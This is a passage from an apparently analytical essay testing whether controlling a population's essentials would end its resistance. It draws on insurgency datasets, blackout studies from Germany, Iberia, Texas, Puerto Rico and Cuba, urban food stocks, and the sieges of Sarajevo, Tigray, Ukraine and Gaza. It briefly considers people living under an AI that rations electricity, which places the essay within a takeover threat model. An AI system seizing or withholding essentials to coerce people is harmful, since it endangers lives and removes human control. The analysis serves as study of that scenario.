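| Support only from non-state groups | 4 | 5 | 44% |
| No outside support | 1 | 12 | 8% |
| Sanctuary that the host gave willingly | 20 | 12 | 63% |
| Sanctuary that the host could not prevent | 3 | 3 | 50% |
| No sanctuary | 3 | 13 | 19% |
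| Country less than 40% urban | 19 | 8 | 70% |
| Country 40–70% urban | 5 | 14 | 26% |
| Country more than 70% urban | 2 | 6 | 25% |

The first row covers all wars with state support minus those in which the sponsor withdrew. Insurgents whose sponsors stayed won 19 of 22 decided wars, whereas those with no outside support won only one of 13 (or three of 18, according to another passage in the monograph). The loss of a sponsor should not have been so damaging if guerrillas mainly needed their own villages.

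Some of this pattern is probably reverse causation, since sponsors have more reason to abandon a losing side. China, for example, switched its support between Angolan groups as their fortunes rose and fell. Connable and Libicki warn that their findings are correlations, and that outside support may go to insurgents who would have won anyway. The data also depend on the analysts' judgement. As a rough rule, Connable and Libicki want a difference of about 20 percentage points before they believe more than chance is involved. The gap between 86 and 8 per cent is far larger, and I would be surprised if reverse causation explained all of it.

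Sanctuary seems to help mainly when the host offers it. Including wars that ended without a clear winner, insurgents won 20 of 42 with willing hosts, 3 of 10 where the host merely failed to keep them out, and 3 of 21 with no sanctuary. Ten cases are too few to rely on, but they suggest that sanctuary helps partly because it comes with a friendly government.

These figures measure victory, whereas the first premise of the reply is about endurance. By 2006, governments had defeated 12 of the 22 insurgencies without outside support. Nearly half had avoided defeat, as one insurgency had won, four had ended in mixed results and five were still fighting.

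UNITA, a rebel movement in Angola, shows how an insurgency can last without winning. It had a rural ethnic base, and its leader, Jonas Savimbi, followed the Maoist practice of self-sufficiency. More than a dozen governments helped it at various times, but none reliably. In 1970 UNITA reportedly carried out less than 5 per cent of the attacks on Angola's Portuguese rulers. It later controlled a good deal of territory but never took the capital, and it fought on until Savimbi's death in 2002.

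### Urban and rural countries

In Connable and Libicki's data, insurgents won 70 per cent of the decided wars in countries less than 40 per cent urban, and 26 per cent in all the others. This fits the reply to Patel, because villagers can feed fighters, and it fits Kalyvas's account, because governments have trouble policing villages. Poverty could also explain it, since less urban countries are poorer and Connable and Libicki found that insurgents rarely succeed in middle-income countries. The urban figures cannot be used to distinguish between these explanations.

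National urbanization rates can also be misleading, because an insurgency needs some countryside that the government does not control, and a largely urban country may still have plenty of it. Colombia is mostly urban, yet the FARC, a communist insurgency, held out in its remote countryside for more than four decades. From about 1981, the group had money from the drug trade.

Insurgents who survive for a long time do not usually win. Seventeen of the 89 insurgencies lasted at least twenty years, and twelve of those had ended by 2006. Governments won seven of the twelve, and insurgents won three.

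### Cutting off tangible support

Paul and his colleagues first studied 30 insurgencies that started and ended between 1978 and 2008, and RAND's *Keys to Successful Counterinsurgency Campaigns Explored* (2010) summarizes that work. It defines tangible support as the insurgents' ability to obtain and replace people, equipment, money, intelligence and sanctuary. Insurgents with popular support usually had tangible support as well, but in the wars where the two favoured different sides, the side favoured by tangible support won.

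Paul, Clarke and Grill (2012), in *Qualitative Comparative Analysis of 30 Insurgencies, 1978-2008*, describe qualitative comparative analysis, in which researchers record whether each condition was present or absent in each war and look for combinations that separate wins from losses. The method suits small samples and allows a condition to have different effects in different wars. With enough conditions and only 30 wars, however, some combination may fit the outcomes by chance.

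*Paths to Victory* partly checked this by extending the comparison to 71 wars, and it still emphasized tangible support. RAND says that the 2013 volumes supersede the earlier study in most respects. In The Strategist's *Paths to victory in the Australian defence and security context*, Paul reports that three conditions were present in every government win and never present together in a loss: the government's forces were adaptable, the government and its troops showed real commitment, and they reduced the insurgents' tangible support.

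This is good evidence that supply matters, but it does not show which sources of supply matter, because rice from a Malayan squatter and a rifle from China both count as tangible support. According to RAND's overview of its research, the population was decisive only when it was the insurgents' main source of such support. In other wars, the main source was presumably a foreign state or an illegal trade.

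The finding is also partly circular. Insurgents who are losing for any reason will find it harder to recruit and raise money, so a drop in tangible support may be a result of defeat. The study would be more informative if it showed that supplies fell before the insurgents began to lose.

### Rough terrain and weak states

Fearon and Laitin argue that rebellion is feasible where the central government is short of money, organization and political strength. Rough terrain helps because rebels can hide from stronger forces. They estimate that in 1945–99 an otherwise typical country had about a 13 per cent chance of civil war in a decade if half of it was mountainous, and about half that if it had almost no mountains. Low income also strongly predicted civil war, and they interpret it mainly as a sign of weak police and armies.

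The result has held up reasonably well. Håvard Hegre and Nicholas Sambanis tested many combinations of variables in 2006, and rough terrain and low income were among the robust predictors. But the outcome measured is whether a war began, so the finding is weak evidence of how long rebels could keep going. The list also leaves out smaller conflicts. Stanford University gives the example of the Basque campaign for independence, which had killed 836 people in three decades. A minimum death toll tends to exclude urban campaigns in rich countries, where a group can survive for years while killing relatively few people.

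Mountainous terrain is a poor measure of how much food rebels can get. Mountains hide people well, but often little food grows there, as the communist main forces found in Vietnam's Central Highlands. The Mekong Delta, by contrast, was flat and had surplus rice. If rebels do better in mountainous countries, they probably do so despite the food supply.

### Telling food, sponsors and terrain apart

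Local food, external support and difficult terrain could each explain why some insurgencies last. A statistical comparison can separate their effects only if enough wars had one without the others. Of the 26 insurgencies that won in Connable and Libicki's sample, 21 had state support, 20 had willing hosts and 19 were in the least urban countries. These totals mean that at least eight winners had all three advantages and at most nine had fewer than two.

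Studies of particular districts avoid some of the problems with national averages. Halvard Buhaug, Scott Gates and Päivi Lujala found in 2009 that conflicts lasted longer when they were far from the capital, along remote borders or in areas with valuable minerals. Duration is a better measure of endurance than victory. But a remote border district is usually rural, hard to police and close to foreign help, so it is still difficult to separate the effects of these conditions.

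Ore Koren's *Food Abundance and Violent Conflict in Africa* (2018) comes closest to measuring local food. He compared maize and wheat yields across small areas and found more conflict, on average, where yields were higher. This fits the idea that armed groups need farms, but government soldiers also need food, and both sides may fight over a good harvest. Counts of violent incidents also do not measure how long either side could hold out.

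Wars in which insurgents lost one advantage but kept the others are more useful for judging how much that advantage mattered. In the late 1990s Malaysia stopped giving sanctuary to Malay Muslim insurgents from southern Thailand. The farms and hills had not changed, but the insurgents' supplies and morale fell, and within a few years the main groups were no longer a serious military force. Their decline suggests that sanctuary had mattered a great deal to these groups. A new revolt began around 2001, so the loss of sanctuary apparently did not remove the reasons for rebellion.

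Greece is a more famous but less clear example. Communist insurgents there relied on Yugoslavia for weapons and refuge until Marshal Tito closed the border in July 1949, and they had lost the war by the end of the year. By the time the border closed, however, they had switched to holding ground against an army about ten times their size. The government had also moved many villagers out of the mountains, which deprived the insurgents of much of their local food.

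Russo's equation for Viet Cong rations has separate terms for local rice production and distance from the border, so it distinguishes two of the factors within a single war. It predicts only the rations, however, and not whether the guerrillas survived.

No existing dataset seems sufficient to estimate how long insurgents would last on local food alone. Based on the comparisons, local food was probably not usually enough for victory.

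### The insurgencies people remember

The insurgencies in Vietnam and Afghanistan are famous because the insurgents won. Connable and Libicki write that most insurgencies fail, and cite a claim that the Latin American revolts modelled on Cuba's failed so badly that not even their names survived. That is exaggerated, since Che Guevara's expedition to Bolivia is well known, but most of the others are obscure.

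Insurgents nevertheless won 26 of the 54 decided wars in the same study, probably because a movement enters the data only if its fight grows into a war. Suppose that 100 groups take up arms, the police crush 80 of them within months, and 10 of the other 20 win. A dataset of wars would show a success rate of 50 per cent, although only 10 per cent of the groups that took up arms had won.

Afghanistan and Vietnam are also unusual among the wars in the data. Their insurgents fought in very rural countries with foreign help and sanctuary across a border, the conditions under which insurgents have won most often. They also fought foreign armies that could withdraw. People who had farms but no sponsor or refuge would resemble the insurgents in the "no outside support" row, who won one in 13 decided wars.

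Fighting in the countryside does not guarantee insurgents food either. Governments won eight of the 27 decided wars in the least urban countries, where insurgents presumably also had farmers nearby. Guevara took a few dozen men into rural Bolivia in late 1966, expecting the peasants to join them. Hardly any did, his men often went hungry, and the army caught him within a year.

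## What blackouts show about urban dependence

According to the reply to Patel, most people today, unlike the guerrillas, cannot feed and supply themselves. Blackouts are a fairly good test of this. When the power fails by accident, engineers try to restore it and other regions usually send help. If someone withheld power deliberately, essentials would probably run out at least as quickly.

### The order in which services fail

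The most detailed projection is *What happens during a blackout* (Petermann, Bradke and colleagues, 2011), written for TAB, the German parliament's technology-assessment office. It examines a power cut that affects several German states for at least two weeks.

| Essential | What stops within hours | How long the rest lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Telephones | Cordless phones and routers at once; local exchanges and mobile masts after 15 minutes to 8 hours | Central exchanges: 8 hours to 4 days |
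| Payments | Card terminals and most cash machines | Bank counters: from a few hours to about a week |
| Piped water | Pumps without generators | Generator fuel at waterworks: about 5 days |
| Sewage | Many of the pumps that lift sewage | Generator fuel at treatment plants: about 5 days |
| Vehicle fuel | Nearly all petrol stations | Car traffic falls sharply after 24 hours |
| Refrigeration | Home freezers and many shop freezers | Cold warehouses: about 24 hours after their generators stop |
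| Hospitals | Scanners, canteens, most hot water | Generator fuel: 1 to 2 days |
| Food in shops | Shops without generators turn customers away, then reopen by torchlight | Shelves empty in 2 to 5 days |

Backup systems mostly protect the centre of each network, so service fails first at the customer's end. A telephone company may have four days of fuel at its central exchange, but a household that relies on a router loses its connection as soon as the power fails. Banks could go on settling payments with one another for the whole two weeks, but their customers would struggle to get cash and could not pay by card.

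Most of the backups also depend on diesel. Hospitals, waterworks, telephone exchanges and farms would all need more of it within one to five days. Germany has large reserves, and tankers can fill up from above-ground tanks by gravity. But it would be hard to decide who needs the fuel most and deliver it to them without working phones.

Hospital generators supply only 5 to 10 per cent of normal power, enough for emergency operating theatres, ventilators and blood storage. Meanwhile, nursing homes and dialysis centres would send their patients to the hospitals. Germany had 60,000 to 80,000 dialysis patients at the time, and people with total kidney failure survive only days or weeks without treatment. Petermann and colleagues expect medical care to collapse within a week unless help comes from outside the region.

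Some details of the 2011 study are out of date. In 2009 about half of Germany's fixed telephone lines were still analogue, and a simple analogue phone draws its power from the exchange. Internet telephony has since replaced nearly all of these lines, so landlines would now fail faster. Euronews (2025) reported that a German government risk analysis of January 2025 described the country's grid as "one of the safest and most stable in the world". This suggests that a long blackout is unlikely, but it doesn't contradict the study's account of the effects one would have.

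Petermann and colleagues believe that such a blackout would make it "almost impossible to prevent a collapse of society as a whole". They had no case of that size to study. Their best German evidence came from the Münsterland, a north-western region that lost power for several days in the snow of 2005. In a survey of 592 residents, 88 per cent had been unable to use a landline and 73 per cent a mobile phone. Some people brought old analogue phones back into use, and crews used mobile pumps and farm slurry tankers to move sewage past pumping stations that had stopped working. The region did not collapse, but it was small and the areas around it still had power.

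### Blackouts of hours or days

Spain and Portugal lost power shortly after 12.30 p.m. on 28 April 2025. According to Digital Substation, a trade publication, full restoration took 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain. Millions of people could not take a train or pay by card. ENTSO-E (2026), the association of European grid operators, published the official investigation the following March. It attributed the blackout to a combination of many technical factors.

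ACER's *Expert panel to investigate blackout in Portugal and Spain* (2025) credits the recovery to hydroelectric plants and other generators, and to power lines from France and Morocco. Most people had power again before the second day of the German timetable, so this blackout provides good evidence about phones, trains and card payments but almost none about food.

The 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout probably killed more people than the official count of seven in Spain. *Exploring all-cause mortality surveillance during the Iberian Peninsula power outage* (García-García, León-Gómez and colleagues, 2025) estimated 147 excess deaths in Spain over three days, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of −35 to 330, so the total is compatible with no increase. The estimate for people aged 65 to 84 is much firmer, at 94 excess deaths with an interval of 63 to 125. A multi-country study, *Excess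 mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout*, found about 160 excess deaths beyond the seven confirmed ones. Its explanations include delayed emergency care and disrupted treatment of chronic illness.

In Texas, an exceptional cold spell in February 2021 caused a shortage of electricity, and grid operators cut off more than 4.5 million homes and businesses, some of them for three days or longer. Pipes froze, pumps stopped, and about half the state's people had problems with their water supply. The state health department counted 246 deaths. BuzzFeed News estimated about 700 by comparing total deaths with the number expected. Many victims died of cold, or of carbon monoxide from generators, cars and grills they were using to keep warm.

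Federal agencies sent generators, water and blankets to Texas, but neighbouring states could send little electricity because the main Texas grid has few connections to the rest of the country. Warmth was the essential with the shortest endurance time in this case, and people died from the cold while they still had food in the house.

### Puerto Rico after Hurricane Maria

Hurricane Maria destroyed Puerto Rico's grid on 20 September 2017. *Changes in Migration and Mortality Among Patients With Kidney Failure*, a study of patients on the island, reports that most residents waited more than 200 days for power to return. It also reports that flooding interrupted water and sanitation for about half the population, and that only 9 of 68 hospitals had power back a month after the storm.

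The first official death toll from Hurricane Maria was 64. The authorities had not been using the standard American procedure for recording deaths that a disaster causes indirectly. A study commissioned by the Puerto Rican government later put the toll at 2,975. According to *Excess mortality and associated community risk factors related to hurricane Maria*, a review of the competing estimates found that 3,000 to 3,500 people may have died by early spring 2018, after allowing for people leaving the island. These estimates include deaths from all the hurricane's effects, including the floods, so the share caused by the blackout is unknown.

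Even 3,500 deaths would be about one in every thousand people in Puerto Rico. That is a terrible toll for a power failure, but society there did not collapse, even though the blackout lasted more than ten times as long as the one in the German scenario.

The main reason is probably that the rest of the United States was still working. Federal agencies shipped in food, water, fuel and generators. Some dialysis centres brought equipment and supplies from the mainland, and well over 100,000 people moved there. Hospitals could run on generators for a month because diesel deliveries continued. Puerto Rico therefore shows that a modern population can survive for months without a grid if supplies keep arriving, but not how long the same population would have lasted without outside help.

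### Cuba's failing grid

Cuba's national grid collapsed in October 2024 and has done so repeatedly since. Infobae's *El incendio en una central termoeléctrica de Cuba* (2026) cites a count by the news agency EFE of eight general blackouts in 2026 by mid-October. CBS News' *Cuba's power grid collapses again, leaving millions without electricity* (2026) counted at least six in September. TV Azteca's *Crisis energética en Cuba* (2026) dates the most recent nationwide collapse to 18 September.

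Cuba's grid collapses tend to be fairly short, though *Cuba Faces Prolonged Blackout Nearly 24 Hours After National Grid Collapse* (Vasquez, 2026) found most of the country still without power a day after the 6 July collapse. The daily power cuts between collapses do more harm. On 16 October the state utility expected to have 740 megawatts available at the evening peak, against expected demand of 2,900. It planned to cut off 75.5 per cent of the country at once, the highest share since it began publishing the statistics in 2022. Much of Cuba had power for less than four hours a day.

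Cuba's power supply was no better in November. Infobae's *Una avería en la línea de 110 kilovoltios deja sin electricidad* (2026) reports that the entire eastern province of Granma lost power on the 13th. The day before, the local utility had admitted that some circuits had been without power for more than 60 hours and that it could promise electricity for at most two hours at a time. On the 30th, according to The Rio Times' *Cuba Outages Persist as Plant Unit Due Back* (2026), the utility was cutting power somewhere in the country during all 24 hours of the day.

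Cuba's blackouts are only partly accidental. Its power plants are old and underfunded, but since January 2026 the United States has also restricted its oil supplies. Cuba has also had much less outside help than Puerto Rico. For years it relied on cheap Venezuelan oil. Some fuel still comes from the United States, which exported 343,000 barrels to Cuba in September, just under six litres for each of the country's 9.4 million people.

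People have adapted better than the German study alone would suggest. Families in Havana cook over firewood on the pavement and pay to charge their phones. Hospitals and other vital services use generators. Even two hours of electricity a day is enough to fill a water tank and charge a phone and a lamp.

The blackouts have not brought down the government either. Cubalex, a human rights organization, recorded 766 protests in the first half of 2026, and at the end of October the government was still asking people to "resist". The protesters wanted their electricity back, and only the government could restore it. People under an AI that was rationing electricity might be in a similar position, though Cuba's government also has police, soldiers and long experience of staying in power.

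### How much food a city holds

The common claim that cities have only three days of food doesn't seem to have a single source. The American journalist Alfred Henry Lewis wrote in 1906 that there were only nine meals (three days' worth) between mankind and anarchy, but he was writing about hunger and public order and had not counted any stocks. More recently, the American Trucking Associations, an industry lobby with an interest in making truckers seem indispensable, warned that serious shortages could begin about three days after trucks stopped running. That warning concerned when shortages begin, which is well before the food runs out.

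The German figures can be broken down into stocks in shops, warehouses and homes. The warehouse figures come from a survey of eight companies that together account for about half of Germany's food trade.

| Where the food is | How long it lasts |
|---|---|
| Shop shelves, with people stocking up | 2–5 days |
| Warehouses, fresh food | 0–10 days, average 4 |
| Warehouses, chilled food | 1–10 days, average 5 |
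| Warehouses, frozen food | 10–50 days, average 22 |
| Warehouses, other food | 7.5–30 days, average 18 |
| Homes in the Münsterland, 2006 | 3 days or more in half of them |

Three days is therefore about right for shop shelves during a rush. But shoppers have moved the food to their kitchens, where it will last longer, though it is now very unevenly distributed.

Household stocks vary widely. In the Münsterland survey, which was not representative, 15 per cent of households had food for six days or more and a third had enough for two days or less. Using the midpoint of each range gives an average of about three and a half days. In a separate national survey, 16 per cent of households said they had no stocks. The government recommended 14 days' worth.

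Petermann and colleagues expect shops and homes to run out of food by the end of the first week if no more arrives. The 18 days of "other" food in warehouses presumably include most of the flour, pasta, rice and tins, which don't need refrigeration. A city that could reach this food might last two or three weeks, or longer on reduced rations. These stocks may be smaller now, since the study describes a general trend towards holding less. The frozen food would spoil early, and people without gas or firewood would find it hard to cook rice.

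A country usually has far more food than its cities do. Germany harvests around 40 million tonnes of grain a year, or about 480 kilograms per person, and most of it goes to animals. A person can live for a year on roughly 200 kilograms, so just after the harvest Germany has enough grain to feed its people for two years if they also eat the grain meant for animals. Some milling could continue in a blackout because many German mills get part of their electricity from local hydropower, but the grain would still have to be transported to the cities.

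### Dependence in the countryside

People in rural Germany live much closer to this grain, but most of them still buy their food in shops, and Petermann and colleagues expect deliveries to the more remote regions to be especially poor in a long blackout. Backup power at telephone exchanges may last only two hours in rural areas, compared with 48 hours in major cities.

According to the study, farms would run out of fuel for their generators and machinery after 24 hours. The average German pig farm had 398 pigs in 2009, and the average poultry farm had 15,200 birds in 2007. A farmer cannot carry enough feed and water to that many animals by hand, and without ventilation many would die. Cows would have to be milked by hand, and few people still have the skill or strength to milk a whole herd that way. For a few days, people nearby would have more meat than they could eat, but they could not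 refrigerate it.

Crops fail more slowly. A winter blackout does hardly any immediate damage in the fields, but a farmer without diesel cannot plough, sow or harvest on a modern scale. One German farmer is usually estimated to feed about 140 people, which is possible only with machines. Villagers could do some of the work by hand, but they would have few suitable tools and almost no draught animals.

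A lack of fertiliser would become a problem over several seasons. By common estimates, synthetic nitrogen feeds nearly half the world's population. At Rothamsted, an English research station, wheat on a plot left unfertilised since the 1840s yields around a tonne per hectare, a small fraction of the yield on the best fertilised plots beside it. The first harvest without fertiliser would be much larger than on that plot, because the soil retains some nutrients.

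Rural people are more likely than city people to have a well, firewood, a garden and a neighbour with a full grain store. Even with little fuel, they would produce far more of their own food than a city could.

### Generators, wells and solar panels

Generators are the obvious way to adapt, but each new one adds to the demand for diesel. Petermann and colleagues think that even buying them for the whole country would give only temporary protection. They see more promise in small local networks with their own renewable power, which could keep running independently after the main grid failed.

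Most rooftop solar panels in rich countries shut down automatically when the grid does, unless the owner has bought a battery or special equipment. Farmers in Helmand can manage with daytime power because they store water, but a city needs electricity after dark. The utility in Artemisa, a province near Havana, admitted in September 2026 that even with its solar parks fully working, it could not cut daily blackouts below 18 hours.

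Water is easier to replace, at least for drinking. In 2011 Germany had about 5,200 emergency wells, independent of the mains. Planners assumed that a typical well would yield 6 cubic metres an hour for 15 hours a day, and that each person would need 15 litres a day. On those assumptions, one well could serve 6,000 people and all 5,200 could serve about 31 million, nearly two fifths of the population. Many of the smaller wells have hand pumps, while others would need a generator.

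Fifteen litres per person is enough for drinking, cooking and a quick wash, though residents of tower blocks would have to carry it upstairs. German sewers need 130 to 150 litres per person to keep waste moving. With only fifteen, toilets and pipes would block, and sewage might drive people out of a city centre before thirst did.

Rationing can make the remaining supplies last longer. Cuba's utility rations electricity by rotating power between circuits. German law lets the authorities release food reserves, requisition trucks and give out rations at selected shops. According to the study, the authorities probably could not distribute the food adequately, because they would not know which shops had run out. Rationing also requires people to accept the authority of whoever imposes it.

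### Growing food in Havana

The best-known attempt to make a modern city grow its own food took place in Cuba in the 1990s. The Soviet Union had bought Cuban sugar at generous prices and supplied oil, fertiliser, animal feed and grain, but this trade collapsed between 1989 and 1991. By 1993 the average Cuban ate roughly a third less than before. Adults lost several kilograms on average, and about 50,000 people developed nerve damage that doctors linked to poor diet.

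Residents of Havana planted vacant lots, yards and balconies. The government gave them the right to use idle land, offered advice and seeds, and later let them sell their surplus. Many gardens used *organopónicos*, raised beds of compost that could produce vegetables on poor soil or over concrete. Within about a decade, urban growers were supplying a large share of the city's fresh vegetables.

Havana's gardens grew vegetables, which contain few calories. Cubans continued to get most of their energy from rice, beans, bread, sugar and oil, much of it imported and sold on the ration. The gardens made a poor diet healthier and more varied, but admirers overstate this when they sometimes describe it as a city feeding itself. Havana also had a year-round growing season, a government that could organize distribution, and ports that stayed open. If food imports had stopped completely in 1991, the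 gardens would have come far too late to replace them.

### Food stores and the first harvest

Radishes are ready about four weeks after sowing, and lettuce after six to eight. But an adult would have to eat about 13 kilograms of radishes a day to get 2,100 calories. Early potatoes take about three months, and maize and dried beans usually take three to five. Winter wheat sown in October is ready the following July or August. Someone in northern Europe who lost supplies in November would have to wait until spring to plant potatoes, so the first useful harvest would be seven or eight months away.

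Space is another obstacle. At 2,100 calories a day, a person living entirely on potatoes would eat about a tonne a year. German commercial growers harvest around 4 kilograms per square metre, so each person would need about 250 square metres. Berlin's 3.7 million people would need 925 square kilometres, which is more than the city's entire area of about 890, including its buildings, streets and lakes. Beginners planting in a park would get smaller harvests. Hungry people also tend to eat their seed potatoes, and they would need several kilograms of these for every hundred they hoped to harvest.

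Potatoes take three months to grow, so a city with two or three weeks of food would run out before the harvest. In a place like Berlin, the harvest would feed only a minority of residents anyway. Many people would have to leave unless food kept coming in.

Suppose that Berlin has two weeks of food and everyone eats half the normal amount for 100 days. They will eat 50 days' worth, 36 more than they have, so deliveries need to average only 36 per cent of normal consumption. In flour, that is about 220 grams per person per day, or roughly 800 tonnes a day for the city. Nobody could smuggle in the 33 truckloads this would take each day past an enemy who controlled the roads, whereas Malayan villagers could smuggle out enough rice for the guerrillas by the spoonful.

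## Modern populations cut off by an enemy in war

The fourth premise of the reply to Patel is that control of essentials would end resistance. Wars are a more direct test of this premise than accidental blackouts. Since 1992, enemies have cut off or attacked the essentials of four large populations, in Sarajevo, Tigray, Ukraine and Gaza.

People who argue over whether a siege worked often don't say what it was meant to achieve. Civilians may suffer hunger, cold and illness, political leaders may surrender by accepting the enemy's main terms, and fighters may stop fighting because they are dead, disarmed or under orders to stop. One of these results does not guarantee another. In 1940, for example, some French people kept fighting after their government signed an armistice with Germany.

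### Sarajevo, 1992–1995

The Bosnian Serb army surrounded Sarajevo, the capital of newly independent Bosnia, in the spring of 1992. Between 350,000 and 400,000 people lived in the government-held part of the city. The besiegers controlled the hills, most of the roads out, and enough of the power, water and gas networks to shut off all three, which they did repeatedly. Serb-held suburbs used some of the same lines, so the two sides bargained over repairs.

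The besiegers let the UN take over Sarajevo's airport in June 1992. By January 1996 a UN airlift had brought in about 160,000 tonnes of supplies, mostly food. That is about a third of a kilogram per day for each of 380,000 people, before subtracting the Serb side's share. This is somewhat more than the 220 grams of flour in the Berlin example, though flights sometimes stopped for weeks or months. In 1993 the defenders dug a tunnel about 800 metres long under the runway and used it to bring in food, fuel and weapons.

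Residents of besieged Sarajevo burned furniture, books and the trees in the parks. They grew vegetables on balconies and carried water home from a brewery that had its own springs. Queuing for water was dangerous, and in July 1993 a mortar shell killed at least eleven people in a queue in the suburb of Dobrinja. Many people lost a lot of weight, but few starved. More than 5,000 civilians were killed in the siege, most of them by shells and snipers.

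The Bosnian army held its lines around Sarajevo for the whole siege, and the government never surrendered the city. The army had more infantry than the besiegers but far fewer heavy weapons, and its attempt to break out in June 1995 failed. Fighting ended that autumn, after NATO bombed the Bosnian Serb army and after Croatian and Bosnian government troops took a good deal of territory in the west.

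Sarajevo's besiegers probably never tried to starve the city into surrender. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia convicted two of their commanders over a campaign of shelling and sniping meant to terrorize civilians. A tighter blockade would also have made Western air strikes more likely. The city also stayed supplied because people on both sides of the front line made money by trading across it, as the political scientist Peter Andreas describes in *Blue Helmets and Black Markets* (2008). Sarajevo shows that a city that grows almost nothing can hold out for more than three years on limited supplies, though it might not have done so without the airlift.

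### Tigray, 2020–2022

Tigray, in northern Ethiopia, has about six million people, most of them farmers. War broke out there in November 2020 between the federal government and the Tigray People's Liberation Front (TPLF), the region's ruling party. Troops from Eritrea and the neighbouring Amhara region fought on the government's side. Tigrayan forces lost the towns within weeks, retreated to the countryside and retook the regional capital, Mekelle, in June 2021.

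The federal government then withdrew most of its troops and cut Tigray off from the national power grid, telecoms, banking and commercial fuel. Eritrea closed off the north, and Amhara forces held the west, including the border with Sudan, so the Tigrayans had no friendly border. They had farms and mountains, but no sponsor comparable to those of the Viet Cong or the mujahideen. They captured many of their heavy weapons from the Ethiopian army.

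The UN estimated that Tigray needed about 100 aid trucks a day. Roughly 10 a day arrived in the second half of 2021, and no road convoy got through from mid-December until the end of March 2022. Aid then increased during a truce and stopped again when fighting resumed in August. In September 2022 a UN commission of human rights experts found reasonable grounds to believe that Ethiopia's federal government was using starvation as a method of warfare. The government rejected this and blamed the Tigray People's Liberation Front (TPLF) for obstructing aid.

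Even farming families in Tigray went hungry, because soldiers had looted grain and killed plough oxen, and farmers had little fertilizer. The World Food Programme found in August 2022 that 89 per cent of people in Tigray were short of food, nearly half of them severely. With the banks closed, families could not withdraw their savings and employers could not pay staff. Some people paid couriers a large commission to bring in cash. Doctors at the main hospital in Mekelle ran out of basic medicines. Estimates of civilian deaths from violence, hunger and lack of treatment, all based on limited data, range from the low hundreds of thousands to 600,000.

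The Tigrayan army kept fighting under the blockade. In the second half of 2021 it advanced hundreds of kilometres south and threatened the road to Addis Ababa, the capital. Government drones helped force it back. In the autumn of 2022 a much larger Ethiopian and Eritrean offensive captured several towns, and on 2 November the TPLF signed an agreement in Pretoria that restored federal authority and required it to disarm. The TPLF gave up many of its heavy weapons in early 2023, but a large number of its fighters stayed under arms for years.

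Of the four cases, this is the closest to surrender, and it happened in the most rural population. Hunger and the lack of medicine probably made the TPLF's leaders readier to sign, but they were also losing on the battlefield, and American and African mediators were pressing both sides to stop. It is hard to say what the blockade would have achieved without the offensive, but it had not ended the war in the sixteen months before then.

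### Ukraine under strikes on its grid

Russia has attacked Ukraine's power system with missiles and drones every winter since October 2022. Hackers had caused a brief blackout in 2015. Outside the territory it occupies, Russia can destroy power stations and substations but does not control them.

The winter of 2025–26 was the hardest of the war. Ukrinform's *Number of civilian casualties rises significantly over past six months* (2025) reports that eight large attacks in October and November led to power restrictions of up to 18 hours a day. *Attacks against Ukraine's energy infrastructure* (2026), by the UN human rights office (OHCHR), describes periods when people had electricity for only a couple of hours a day. According to UN News (2026), the office counted at least 423 attacks on power generation, transmission and distribution.

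The strikes on heating did more harm than power cuts alone would have done. Most urban households in Ukraine get heat and hot water through pipes from central plants, and repair crews cannot quickly replace a wrecked plant. The Ukraine Health Cluster (2026), a group of aid agencies, reported that nearly 6,000 apartment buildings in Kyiv lost heating on 9 January, when it was about −17 to −20°C. A month later a city official told The Kyiv Independent that 1,100 buildings on the east bank of the Dnipro could not get their heating back that season. Public Interest Journalism Lab, a Ukrainian reporting project, estimates that between 1 million and 1.5 million people in Kyiv were without heat in January and February.

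Ukraine nevertheless had far more outside supply than Sarajevo or Tigray. Trains and trucks carried food, diesel, generators and spare transformers across its western border throughout the war, and it imported electricity from the European grid. Its remaining nuclear plants kept running most of the time. It also grows much more grain than it consumes. In the endurance formula, the attacks mainly reduced the supply of electricity and heat and had little effect on food.

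JURIST's *Russia attacks on Ukraine energy grid cause severe harm* (2026) describes residents improvising to keep warm by heating bricks on gas stoves and warming tents indoors with candles, both of which are dangerous. The authorities put up large heated tents, known as "points of invincibility" according to Novaya Gazeta Europe (2026). *Energy attacks amid an unusually harsh winter* (2026), by the UN's monitors in Ukraine (HRMMU), also describes visits to such tents. Kyiv's mayor urged residents to leave if they had somewhere warmer to stay, and said about 600,000 people had left the capital in January.

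The attacks have continued. The attack of 13 October 2026 damaged 26 energy sites and cut off at least 600,000 people, according to President Zelenskyy's figures, cited in *The War on the Grid* (Global Rift, 2026), a post on a little-known blog. The Kyiv Independent's *Russia unleashes biggest mass attack on Ukraine's energy this year* (2026) describes Russia's attack of 3 November as the largest of the year. The attack hit ten regions and stopped generation at three power stations belonging to DTEK, the largest private energy company. Many residents of Kyiv had begun to leave again before winter.

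The Ukrainian army is still fighting, and the government has not accepted Russia's terms. Public Interest Journalism Lab writes that the attacks had no direct impact on the fighting, which is probably true of the front line, where units have their own fuel and generators. The attacks must have done the army some indirect harm, since arms factories need electricity and air defence missiles used to protect power stations are not available to protect brigades.

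The effect on morale is less clear. In Gallup's surveys, the share of Ukrainians who wanted to fight until victory fell from 73 per cent in 2022 to 24 per cent in 2025, while the share who wanted negotiations as soon as possible rose from 22 to 69 per cent, though wanting negotiations is not the same as wanting to surrender. The blackouts may have contributed to this shift, but so did three years of casualties and doubts about American support.

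Ukraine's large army, foreign weapons and foreign money explain most of its endurance. The attacks also gave people little reason to submit, since a family in a freezing flat could not get its heating back by submitting. According to Public Interest Journalism Lab, coordinated social media bots blamed the outages on corruption to turn people's anger against the Ukrainian authorities.

### Israel's control of supplies to Gaza

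Gaza is the case in which one side came closest to controlling everything an urban population needed. About 2.1 million people live there, in 365 square kilometres. On 7 October 2023, Hamas, the Islamist movement that governed Gaza, led an attack on Israel that killed about 1,200 people, and the attackers took some 250 hostages. Two days later Israel's defence minister, Yoav Gallant, ordered a "complete siege" with no electricity, food or fuel.

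Before the war, Israel supplied more than half of Gaza's electricity and roughly a tenth of its water. It could also block the fuel for Gaza's own power plant, wells and desalination works. After May 2024, its troops also held Gaza's border with Egypt. In November 2024, the International Criminal Court issued arrest warrants for Gallant and the prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, on charges that include using starvation as a method of warfare. Israel denies the charges and contests the court's jurisdiction.

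The IPC Famine Review Committee's *Conclusions and Recommendations* (2025) put Gaza's minimum food needs at about 62,000 tonnes a month, or roughly a kilogram per person per day. The Integrated Food Security Phase Classification (IPC) is a UN-backed system that grades hunger from Phase 1 to Phase 5, and the committee is a group of independent specialists who check any finding of famine. No food entered Gaza between 2 March and 19 May 2025, and deliveries remained well below the minimum for the next two months.

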